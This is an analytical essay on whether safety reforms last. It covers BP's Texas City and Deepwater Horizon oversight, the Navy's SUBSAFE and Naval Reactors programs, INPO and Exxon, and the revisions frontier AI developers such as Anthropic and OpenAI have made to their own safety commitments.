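On May 8, 2007, BP (2007) announced that its board had appointed L. Duane Wilson, one of the Baker Panel's 11 members, to review each year how its five U.S. refineries were carrying out the panel's recommendations. *BP Names Ind. Expert to Review Safety Systems* (PI Process Instrumentation, 2007) reported that he would serve for at least five years. The panel had also asked BP's board to publish its own yearly progress report.

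Wilson could not order a repair, but he reported to directors who could replace a manager for failing to make one. He also knew what the panel had meant by its recommendations. But he was judging a program he had helped to design, and might not notice if it addressed the wrong problems.

In his report on 2009, Wilson found that BP had met nearly all of its milestones for the year but still had a lot of work left. OSHA's inspectors spent about six months at the Texas City refinery that year and reached a much harsher conclusion.

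### The penalties at Texas City

OSHA settled with BP on September 22, 2005, six months after the Texas City explosion. BP paid $21 million, then OSHA's largest penalty. It also agreed to hire an independent auditor, follow all of the auditor's feasible recommendations, and check whether individual pieces of equipment had adequate pressure relief. BP had four years to finish this work.

OSHA's *Fact Sheet on BP 2009 Monitoring Inspection* describes what inspectors found between May and October 2009. On October 29, OSHA proposed penalties of $87.43 million.

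| Alleged violation | Instances | Proposed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished from 2005: automatic shutdown systems not up to the industry standard | 242 | $50.82 million |
| Unfinished from 2005: missing studies of pressure relief devices | 28 | $5.88 million |
| New: deficient pressure relief | 411 | $28.77 million |
| New: no operating limits in written procedures | 28 | $1.96 million |

The Department of Labor, OSHA's parent agency, fined BP $7,000 a day for 30 days for each unfinished item. The independent auditor had recommended the standard for shutdown systems, the largest item, in June 2006, so BP had known about it for more than three years. Four more people had died in separate accidents at the refinery since the explosion, including a BP employee killed in January 2008 when the top of a pressure vessel blew off.

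BP disputed the allegations. It had asked for more time, but OSHA refused two weeks before announcing the penalties. OSHA and BP agreed in 2010 that the company had completed about 660 of the actions required in 2005, including shutting down the unit that exploded (OSHA, 2010). OSHA had also mistakenly counted 29 violations twice, and it reduced the penalty for unfinished work from $56.7 million to $50.61 million.

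Wilson and OSHA could both have been right about 2009. Wilson's milestones measured progress against a schedule, while OSHA counted pieces of equipment that still did not meet a requirement after the deadline had passed. A company that plans 100 tasks for the year and finishes 98 has met 98 percent of its milestones, whether it has 200 dangerous valves left to fix or none. A monitor should therefore report what remains unsafe as well as what the company has finished. Wilson did mention the remaining work in general terms, but the milestone count was better publicity for BP.

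The penalties also led BP to make changes. In August 2010 BP agreed to pay the $50.61 million and set aside $500 million for safety at the refinery. It also had to send OSHA detailed quarterly progress reports and let outside experts audit the work. BP said it completed this agreement on schedule in March 2012. That year it also settled all but 30 of the 439 new violations, and the Department of Labor announced that BP had corrected the settled ones or would by the end of the year.

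Even so, enforcement was slow. Seven years after the explosion, BP still had not fixed some of the hazards that OSHA cited in 2009, partly because it could safely install some equipment only during maintenance shutdowns. OSHA's settlement also covered only the Texas City refinery.

### Why the offshore regulator was a weak check

Offshore drilling had a different regulator, the Minerals Management Service. It had inspectors, it had to approve many decisions about a well, and its mandate had no end date. NASA's advisers and BP's expert each lacked access, power or permanence. The Service had all three, but it was weakened by a conflict of interest.

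The Department of the Interior created the Minerals Management Service in 1982, after congressional hearings about inefficient management of offshore resources. The agency leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them and regulated their safety. An inspector who stopped a rig therefore also delayed the government's income from its oil. NASA had a similar problem on a smaller scale in 1990, when auditors found that shuttle projects were paying for their own safety reviewers.

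The conflict of interest was only part of the problem. The agency also lacked rules on interpreting pressure tests and on studying major hazards rigorously. Moving revenue collection to another office would not have produced those rules, although an agency that benefits from drilling has less reason to write them.

In its July 2026 order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, the Department of the Interior argued that the disaster's root causes were mainly operational failures by companies, not flaws in how the agency was organized. The companies did make the fatal decisions, but the regulator was supposed to catch their mistakes, and it had approved the deep cement plug, one of the nine risky decisions at Macondo.

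### Offshore reforms since 2010

The government started to break up the agency in May 2010, while oil was still flowing into the Gulf. A separate office took over collecting revenue. In 2011 the rest became two bureaus, one for leasing and environmental review and the other, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), for safety.

The government also required companies to adopt a Safety and Environmental Management System, a written program for finding hazards, controlling them and auditing the results. The industry's guidance on these programs had previously been voluntary. BSEE (2025) planned in that year's agenda to adopt a newer edition of the guidance, with more on managing risk, and to update the audit requirements. Audits matter because a company can have such a system and barely use it, as BP did in the Gulf.

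The most detailed reform was the well control rule of April 2016, which took six years to write. It set requirements for blowout preventers, well design, cementing and real-time well monitoring. The timeline in the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* (2026) shows that each new president since then has ordered a review of the rule.

- In April 2017 President Trump ordered the department to reconsider the rule. BSEE loosened it in May 2019, after reportedly granting 1,700 waivers.
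- In January 2021 President Biden ordered a review of the 2019 version. BSEE restored some of the requirements in August 2023.
- In January 2025 President Trump, in his second term, ordered agencies to remove burdens on energy production. BSEE proposed loosening the rule again in February 2026.

The Department of the Interior described its 2019 changes to the offshore well control rules differently under different presidents. *BSEE Finalizes Improved Blowout Preventer and Well Control Regulations* (2019) presented them as removing unnecessary burdens while maintaining safety. *Interior Department Finalizes Well Control Rule to Strengthen Offshore Safety Standards* (2023) said the same changes had "weakened certain safety provisions."

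The changes themselves were smaller than this suggests. BSEE left most of the 2016 rule alone in 2019, and its latest proposal is narrow.

| Subject | 2023 rule | February 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Starting to investigate a failed blowout preventer | Within 90 days | Within 120 days |
| Reports of failures | To BSEE and to an outside body that collects them | Only to the outside body, if BSEE has chosen one |
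| Qualifications of the independent experts who certify equipment | Companies send them to BSEE | Companies keep them and show BSEE on request |
| Ability to seal the well at the highest expected surface pressure | Required, with some exceptions | Unchanged |

BSEE reasonably argued that without the longer deadline, companies might have to raise a blowout preventer from the seabed too early. It also said it would still be able to see the failure data. But the burden looks trivial given BSEE's estimate in the Federal Register (2026) that the change would save the whole industry $434,412 over ten years. BP was paying more than that to hire the Deepwater Horizon for a single day. BSEE does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026.

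This history is quite different from the decay at NASA. The rule loosened and tightened with elections, not because people forgot the Deepwater Horizon. BSEE also had to publish each change in advance, invite comments and give reasons, and environmental groups sued over the 2019 version. A formal rule can still be weakened, but it is much harder to do so unnoticed. The reported 1,700 waivers are more worrying because companies can get them one at a time without public debate. However, the number means little without knowing how many requests were routine.

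The reorganization did not last as well as the rule. On July 10, 2026, the Department of the Interior merged the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration. The department said the two bureaus had duplicate leadership, computer systems and support staff, and already had offices in the same places. It kept revenue collection separate and left the safety regulations in force. It also said inspectors had made nearly 12,000 visits to oil and gas structures in 2025.

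Keeping revenue separate preserves the most important part of the 2010 reform. But the spill's investigators had also objected to combining leasing with safety, according to *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, a statement from NRDC, an environmental group that opposes the merger. One director now has to promote and police drilling, and the order cites the administration's "energy dominance" priorities as a reason for the merger. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that former investigators have warned this could weaken oversight. Two days before the order, senior Democrats asked Congress's auditors to investigate, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, 2026).

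It is too early to know whether the warnings are right. The new director has until April 2027 to settle the bureau's structure, including clear lines of authority for safety enforcement, and until July 2027 to report on improvements to inspections. Meanwhile, the department has continued to loosen its rules. In August 2026 it proposed easing the safety requirements for Arctic drilling, its second attempt under President Trump (Anchondo, 2026, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*).

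### The Chemical Safety Board's long follow-up

Most of the bodies that investigated these accidents disbanded soon after they reported. The Chemical Safety Board is permanent, and it keeps each recommendation open until it is satisfied with the response or decides that further effort is pointless. It cannot fine a company or order a repair, so it relies on persistence and publicity.

Safety recommendations can take a long time to carry out. In October 2009, more than two years after the Board's final report on Texas City, Board chairman John Bresland said that ten recommendations were still open and urged BP to carry them out quickly. By the twentieth anniversary of the explosion, in March 2025, the Board had closed 25 of its 26 recommendations.

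This is an impressive record for an agency that cannot enforce its recommendations, and several of the changes, such as the industry's standard on process safety indicators, extended well beyond BP. But closing a recommendation only means that the Board has stopped pursuing it. A change made in 2010 may no longer be in place in 2025, and decay is easiest to miss after the follow-up ends.

Two months after the anniversary, the White House proposed closing the Board. The Spokesman-Review reported that the White House wanted Congress to cancel the agency's funding permanently by the end of September 2026, and that the Board itself requested a budget of zero dollars. The administration argued that the Board duplicated work OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency could do, according to Chemistry World's *Congress rescues industry watchdog earmarked for closure by Trump administration*.

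All three agencies investigate chemical accidents, so their work overlaps somewhat, but the Board also examines whether the regulators did enough. After Texas City, it told OSHA to improve its inspections, a conclusion OSHA would have been less likely to reach about itself. The Board is also inexpensive; the penalties OSHA proposed at Texas City in 2009 would fund it for about six years.

Congress rejected the closure. The House had allocated $8.2 million and the Senate $14.4 million, and in January 2026 both voted by large majorities for a bill that included $14 million, as Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* reported. President Trump signed it on January 23.

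The White House again proposed no funding for the Board in its budget for the fiscal year beginning in October 2026, its sixth attempt since 2017 to defund the agency, while Republicans in Congress proposed a cut of more than 40 percent (OPB, 2026). The Board was investigating a chemical disaster in Longview, Washington, at the time. Congress had still not finished that year's spending bills in mid-November (Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, *Congress Must Enact Strong Guardrails for 2027 in Spending Bills to Rein*, 2026), so the Board's funding for the rest of the year remained uncertain.

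## Safety programs that lasted for decades

After the loss of Columbia and after the Macondo blowout, investigators looked for organizations that had kept a safety reform working long after the accident that prompted it. Both chose the U.S. Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE. The Columbia investigators also studied the Navy's reactor program, and the oil spill investigators also studied the nuclear power industry's inspection body and Exxon, a BP competitor that had its own disaster in 1989.

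### SUBSAFE

The submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive on April 10, 1963, killing all 129 people on board. Nobody knows the exact cause, but Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, gave Congress the Navy's theory. About 3,000 of the Thresher's pipe joints had to withstand the full pressure of the sea. During the submarine's last stay in a shipyard, workers used ultrasound, then a new technique, to check as many joints as they could without delaying the ship. They checked 145 and found that 14 percent were substandard, which suggests that more than 400 of the 3,000 were bad.

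At least one joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water shorted out electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to surface by blowing air into the ballast tanks, but ice apparently formed in the air pipes and blocked them.

The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months later and gave it the narrow purpose of keeping water out of a submarine and getting the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. Other programs deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. The Navy marks a boundary on each submarine's plans around the parts that matter for this purpose, and SUBSAFE's rules apply only inside it.

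SUBSAFE's narrow scope probably makes it easier to enforce strictly. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the Navy granted few waivers from SUBSAFE's requirements. The shuttle program had so many waivers that one more would have caused little alarm.

Work inside the boundary needs a written record, such as a weld form or test result, signed by the person who did it. The Navy keeps these records for the life of the submarine. If a record is missing, the Navy has no basis for certifying the submarine, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done," as Sullivan put it. Under SUBSAFE, a missing form is enough to hold up a submarine, whereas Columbia's managers would not request pictures of the wing until engineers had evidence of danger.

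The Navy also has to keep the certification valid. Anyone who reopens a certified system for repairs must document the work and restore it to its certified condition. Critical parts also need periodic inspections for wear.

SUBSAFE divides authority among three separate offices:

- Program managers build and maintain submarines and are responsible for cost and schedule.
- The technical authority sets the requirements and decides whether to allow an exception.
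- The safety and quality office runs SUBSAFE and audits everyone's compliance.

Each office can stop a certification until someone resolves the problem. A program manager who is over budget can still choose a cheaper design, but only from designs the technical authority has already accepted.

Auditors examine each submarine's records and a sample of its equipment after construction and after major maintenance. They also audit the organizations that do the work, including contractors and Navy headquarters.

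Every year, employees of the command that runs SUBSAFE watch a video about the Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. This is a sensible way to handle staff turnover, since few people working in 2003 could remember the Thresher's sinking in 1963. NASA, by contrast, had not used any of its past accidents to train new engineers, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board.

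### SUBSAFE's record

The Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Since SUBSAFE began, it has lost one, the Scorpion, in 1968. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program's (2025) list of nuclear submarines shows no later loss up to December 2024.

At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 20 submarines in that time. Submarines also improved in other ways, but suppose those improvements alone had cut the rate to one loss every ten years. If losses are random, the chance of one or none in 61 years would still be only about 2 percent. This is much stronger evidence than the shuttle's 87 safe flights, although it can't show which part of the program made the difference.

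The Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified when it sank five years after the Thresher, so the program had still not reached every submarine. Sullivan said the evidence suggests that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss. BP's new management system had also not fully reached its Gulf drilling when the Macondo well blew out. But the Navy limited how deep a submarine could dive until it was recertified, while BP let its rigs keep drilling as before.

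SUBSAFE also decayed. In the mid-1980s, audits found discrepancies, and several certified components failed or caused incidents. The Navy made the safety and quality office independent in September 1985, 22 years after the program began, and had a group of senior experts review the work. The loss of Challenger in January 1986 added urgency. The reviewers found complacency "fostered by past success," and people had begun to treat requirements as goals.

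NASA suffered the same decay after a similar number of years, but the Navy caught its own without losing a submarine. The audits helped, but the component failures were also a warning, and the Navy may have been lucky that none of them was worse.

The Columbia investigators described SUBSAFE as "relatively immune to budget pressures." Two months after they published this, Sullivan told Congress that mandatory downsizing was still a problem. The Navy had hired more than 1,000 engineers since 1998 but had a net gain of only 300, and he worried about its ability to oversee submarine construction and maintenance in the near future. He had a reason to ask for more staff, but he also knew the program firsthand.

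### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors, the office responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion, was created in response to a hazard rather than an accident. Admiral Hyman Rickover founded it in 1948 and ran it for more than 33 years. The program depended so heavily on him that it could easily have faded when he retired in 1982.

President Reagan tried to prevent this with an executive order, reproduced by the Reagan Library (1982). Under the order:

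- The director serves for eight years. The Secretaries of the Navy and Energy can end the term early only if both agree.
- The director must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion.
- The same person heads the program in both departments and has direct access to both Secretaries.
- The director sets and enforces reactor safety standards and has a say in choosing the people who run the reactors.

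Congress wrote these provisions into law in 1984 and again in 1999 (Bowman, 2003, *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science*). It restated them in December 2025, and the order remains in force "until changed by law" (U.S. Code, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, 2025). Nobody in the Navy could reorganize Naval Reactors without going to Congress, whereas NASA's Administrator was able to move control of the shuttle program back to Johnson Space Center in 1996 over the objections of the man running it.

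Directors do not always serve the full term. Two in a row served from 1996 to 2004 and from 2004 to 2012, but the next, John Richardson, left in 2015 when he was promoted to lead the Navy.

Unlike SUBSAFE, Naval Reactors puts safety and engineering under one director, who is responsible for designing the reactors, training their crews and keeping them safe. The director does not command the ships. The fleet runs its reactors within limits that Naval Reactors sets, and an admiral who needs a submarine at sea can't relax them. NASA, by contrast, mistakenly made its shuttle program manager responsible for both safety and schedule.

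Some of the office's habits are easy to copy. Its engineers record the reason for every technical requirement, so anyone who later wants to drop one can see what it was for. If nobody offers a dissenting opinion on a decision, managers have to examine it critically themselves. Since 1996 the office has taught its staff about the Challenger accident. In May 2003, three months after losing Columbia, NASA sent 45 senior managers to the Navy for a seminar on Challenger.

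By December 2024 the Navy's reactors had run for more than 7,600 reactor-years. The Department of Energy's *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* says that no reactor accident on an American vessel has harmed people or the environment. If so, the true rate of such accidents is probably below 1 in 2,500 reactor-years, by the same reasoning that gave 1 in 30 flights for the shuttle. At that upper limit, the current fleet of 97 reactors would have such an accident about every 26 years.

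This is an excellent record, but it excludes the Thresher, whose reactor shut down and left the submarine without propulsion as it flooded.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, alongside stricter government rules. That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a nonprofit whose board consists mainly of their chief executives.

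*Changing Business as Usual* describes how the Institute worked in 2010, when it covered 104 reactors at 66 sites. It inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other companies' plants for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site. They also watched operators handle simulated emergencies.

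The Institute then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and showed them every site's grade. About 40 percent of sites received a 1. An executive whose site received a 4 had to explain it to the others at the meeting, and a site that received a 5 had to shut down. No site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

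The grades also affected what the utilities paid for insurance. The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage and lost power at the plants, could see the grades and charged the best sites lower premiums. A utility that left the Institute would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and none had ever tried. A utility with a badly run plant pays more for insurance even in years without an accident, whereas Transocean's directors could take away bonuses only after something had gone wrong.

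The inspectors' skill was another advantage. The Institute could match industry salaries, which government agencies often struggle to do. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, a little under $1 million per reactor.

The Institute established its power at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems there, including workers asleep on the job. The Institute sent letters and scheduled more inspections, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, eventually ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner proposed a plan for restarting it, a panel convened by the Institute condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The Institute could have a real effect, but at Peach Bottom that took more than three years and a shutdown ordered by the regulator.

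The public never sees the grades, so people who live near a plant can't check whether it received a 1 or a 4. The Institute also removes the plant's name when it shares lessons with the rest of the industry. This secrecy probably makes operators more candid, and the Institute does tell the regulator about serious problems.

The Deepwater Horizon investigators thought the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had probably helped make the nuclear industry safer. They contrasted it with the American Petroleum Institute, which both wrote safety standards and lobbied for the oil companies. Some people in the oil industry told the investigators that the petroleum institute's standards had increasingly become the "lowest common denominator" that nearly every company could already meet.

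### Exxon after the Valdez

The tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Exxon spent about $2.1 billion on the cleanup. In 1992 it introduced the Operations Integrity Management System, whose 11 elements include design and maintenance, control of changes, emergency planning and accident investigation. Exxon applied the system to its whole business, not just to tankers. Its chief executive, Rex Tillerson, told the Deepwater Horizon investigators in 2010 that the system guided more than 80,000 employees, as well as contractors, around the world.

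Exxon is a useful case because, unlike the Navy, it had competitors and shareholders. But the evidence that its system worked is thin, and most of it comes from the company. Exxon reported no spills from its ships between 2006 and 2009, a measure relevant to the Valdez spill. It also cited record-low injury rates, the same kind of measure that misled BP, and a perfect score from a firm that rates corporate governance for investors.

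Exxon's system resembles BP's Operating Management System, but in 2010 Exxon's was 18 years old and BP's was only two. Comparing them therefore reveals little about which company was better at reform. Exxon's record does show that a large oil company could keep such a system for a long time and stay in business.

### What the programs have in common

| Feature | Programs that have it | NASA before Columbia | BP before Macondo |
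|---|---|---|---|
| Covers every operation with the hazard | All four, though SUBSAFE took years | Fixed the booster joint but tolerated falling foam | Left hired rigs out of its major accident studies |
| Someone outside the operation controls the standards | SUBSAFE, Naval Reactors | The shuttle program could waive its own requirements | A senior engineer did not know who was accountable for following them |
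| Operators must keep proving that they are safe | SUBSAFE, Naval Reactors, the Institute | A certificate for each flight, based largely on the program's own analysis | A strict review of each well, but only before drilling |
| Skilled inspectors from outside the operation keep coming back | SUBSAFE, Naval Reactors, the Institute | Advisers without power, and far fewer government inspections | A yearly review, but only of refineries |
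| Staff regularly study past accidents | SUBSAFE, Naval Reactors | Informal | Lessons from Grangemouth posted on an internal network |
| The organization's own leaders can't easily drop it | Naval Reactors, the Institute | The Administrator reversed a major reform in 1996 | BP chose its own scope and dates |

Exxon may have more of these features than the table credits it with, since its published account is short on detail.

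Coverage is the only feature that all four programs clearly share, and BP lacked it most obviously. NASA's main weakness was that the people who controlled the shuttle's standards also had to launch it on time.

The last feature in the table matters most in quiet years. SpaceNews reported that Harold Gehman, who chaired the Columbia investigation, told Congress in October 2003 that he did not want to rely on top managers to step in once "cost and schedule pressures have resumed." Less than two years later, NASA depended on its new Administrator to step in and force the shuttle program to deal with ice on the tank.

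### Problems with learning from success

Investigators chose these programs for their good records, so the features listed above may include some that many failed programs also had. A good record can also be misleading. In 2011, the spill investigators praised civil aviation too, including the practice of letting Boeing's own engineers approve technical data on the government's behalf. Congressional investigators criticized that practice after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

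The same report describes two failures of self-policing. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program, which the agency's chairman called "fundamentally flawed" after the banks misjudged the housing market. Electric utilities persuaded the government to rely on a voluntary plan for storing coal ash, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of it. Neither program was backed by a regulator with power comparable to the nuclear regulator's authority to close a plant. The Institute's record is therefore weak evidence of how well an industry can police itself without such a regulator.

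The Columbia investigators came close to finding a useful comparison group. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit with about 2,200 technical staff, independently checks rockets for the U.S. Air Force and has no schedule or cost targets of its own. The rockets it checked failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. The Air Force may have bought rockets that were already more reliable, so the checks may not explain the whole difference.

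Money and competition are another problem. The Navy has no rivals that can take its customers by cutting corners on safety. In *Statement of Admiral William Houston* (April 2026), Houston thanked Congress for its "historically strong support" of Naval Reactors, but said that many of the program's buildings dated from the 1940s and that recruiting experts was getting harder. Most American utilities were regional monopolies when they founded the Institute, so they could share their weaknesses without losing business. Exxon, the only one of the four that faced strong competition throughout, has the weakest evidence of success.

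These programs have also had serious failures:

- **Falsified steel tests.** The head of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, pleaded guilty in 2021 to faking strength and toughness results for steel that went into Navy submarines. The fraud covered more than 240 batches and ran from 1985 to 2017. SUBSAFE relies on signed records, and for three decades the Navy failed to notice that some of them were false.
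- **Davis-Besse.** In March 2002 workers at this nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the cooling water. The corrosion had gone on for years, despite visits from both the Institute's inspectors and the regulator's.
- **Torrance.** An explosion at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, in February 2015 injured four workers and threw debris close to a tank of highly toxic acid. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board blamed weaknesses in how the refinery managed process safety.

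None of these failures killed anyone, but at Davis-Besse and Torrance that was partly luck. The steel fraud is the most troubling for SUBSAFE, because to expose it the Navy would have had to retest some of the steel itself rather than require more paperwork.

The case for copying the whole list is therefore weak, but the evidence supports parts of the list. SUBSAFE's decline in the 1980s shows that even a successful program with strict rules and a vivid founding disaster can decay, and that people with the authority to act can reverse the decay before anyone dies. BP's experience shows what happens when a company doesn't cover every hazardous operation, so the value of full coverage doesn't depend on the success stories.

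The three programs with the best evidence also do not rely on their leaders' commitment alone, which seems significant. A submarine without its records can't dive freely, changing the status of Naval Reactors takes an act of Congress, and a utility with a poor grade pays more for insurance. As far as the public record shows, Exxon's managers could have weakened their system whenever they chose.

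## How frontier AI developers have changed their safety commitments

The companies that train the most capable AI models mostly write their own safety rules. Each major developer publishes a safety framework, a policy that states which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a stated danger level. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted one.

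No disaster prompted these frameworks. They are promises about models that did not exist yet, so a company may find out years later that a promise is far harder to keep than it expected.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's original policy consisted of if-then rules. If a model became able to do something dangerous, such as help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place. It called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic would pause development and deployment.

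Anthropic loosened parts of the policy well before 2026, as the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) shows:

- **October 2024:** It let up to six months of improvements to a model accumulate before a full assessment, instead of three. It also replaced several fixed testing rules with general ones.
- **March 2025:** It stopped promising to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one.
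- **May 2025:** It decided that its ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It put its ASL-3 safeguards into use the same month.

Anthropic gave a reason each time. It said the three-month schedule had pushed its teams to test often instead of thoroughly, and that the few employees able to steal a model did not add much to the risk. These small, reasonable-sounding steps look a lot like drift, but Anthropic also added rules in the same period, including a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The May 2025 change is the hardest to defend because Anthropic relaxed the standard just as it took effect, which gives people reason to suspect that the company could not meet it.

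The rewrite of February 24, 2026 went much further.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Security against theft by state-backed hackers | Required for more capable models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that can replace an entry-level researcher | Anthropic must show that it has made the risks acceptable | No longer a threshold |
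| Safeguards for future models | Set out two levels ahead | Set out one level ahead |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Not covered |
| Overall risk assessment | Not required | A public report every three to six months |
| Safety goals | No public roadmap | A public roadmap, not binding |
| Outside review of the risk assessment | Not required | Required in limited circumstances |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could dramatically speed up AI research, in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument about its own, it will wait until its safeguards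 are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Competitive pressure is probably strongest in exactly that situation.

In its new risk reports, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The reports also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, if those pose significant extra risks. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors, must approve any report in which Anthropic defends a decision largely by arguing that competitors' models are dangerous anyway. An outside reviewer must examine any report that covers a highly capable model and whose public version leaves out important information.

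### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic's main argument is that one company's pause could make the world less safe. If it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) also described three problems with the old policy:

- Tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory study took so much time that more powerful models were available by the end.
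- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety, so Anthropic could not count on them to make its competitors take similar precautions.
- The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. The RAND Corporation has said that its highest security level for AI models is not currently achievable.

Williams and Freund also write that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force the company into expensive safeguards or a pause.

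These are serious arguments, but Anthropic conceded in the new policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen." It gave up the commitment because it expected competition to make a pause harmful.

The harshest critics say that Anthropic broke its word. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) quotes Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks, as saying of the leading companies that "they've all broken promises now." His colleague Sabina Nong said that Anthropic would now consider a pause only if its competitors did the same. This understates Anthropic's remaining commitment, because the company still promises to delay if it has a clear lead, whatever its competitors do.

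Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, answered the charge in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He admitted that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast."

The older texts support him only in part. As Williams and Freund explain, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024, Anthropic broadened this exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The commitment that Anthropic dropped in 2026 was therefore already weaker than the nearly unconditional one it made in 2023. The exception was in a footnote, though,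 and Anthropic did little to correct people who thought the pause was binding.

The phrase "broken promise" is fair if it means that Anthropic let people rely on a commitment and then withdrew it. But critics have not identified a model that Anthropic released when its policy required a pause, so the phrase is too strong if it means that Anthropic violated the policy.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later viewed it more favorably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they argue that openly dropping the commitment was better than keeping it and then using the exception. But they also point out that a report of high risk will alarm people less than a pause would, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Honesty about a constraint is valuable, but it does not provide the protection that a pause would have.

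### The new policy in practice

Anthropic revised its policy again in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), effective April 2, adding that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations its rules about competitors did not cover. Anthropic described this as a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. Being free to pause does not oblige the company to do so, so the addition restored very little of the old commitment.

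Version 3.1 also redefined the threshold for automated research. Anthropic would now consider it met if AI could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observed or expected AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. Including expected progress made the threshold easier to reach, which arguably tightened the policy. By July 8, the company had issued *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Frequent revisions let a company correct mistakes quickly but make it hard for outsiders to track what it has promised.

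In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and said the report had understated this acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

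The outside reviewer was therefore able to disagree publicly with the company, as a good reviewer should be. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster, so the public has to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see.

Anthropic weakened its requirements in the February rewrite, less than nine months before saying it had reached the threshold. Under the old policy, research automation on this scale would have required security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves, and without that security Anthropic would have had to pause or use its exception. Under the new policy, it has to report, accept review and work on its roadmap.

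### OpenAI's pledge and its competitor clause

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to align superintelligent AI, which means getting it to pursue the goals its developers intend. The company promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and never gave it anything close to 20 percent.

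OpenAI apparently failed to carry out this pledge rather than withdrawing it in a revised policy. It published no accounts that would let anyone check whether it kept the pledge, though it could say that the four years run until mid-2027 and that it still has several teams working on alignment. But a team that has to ask for every allocation has the same problem NASA's safety offices had.

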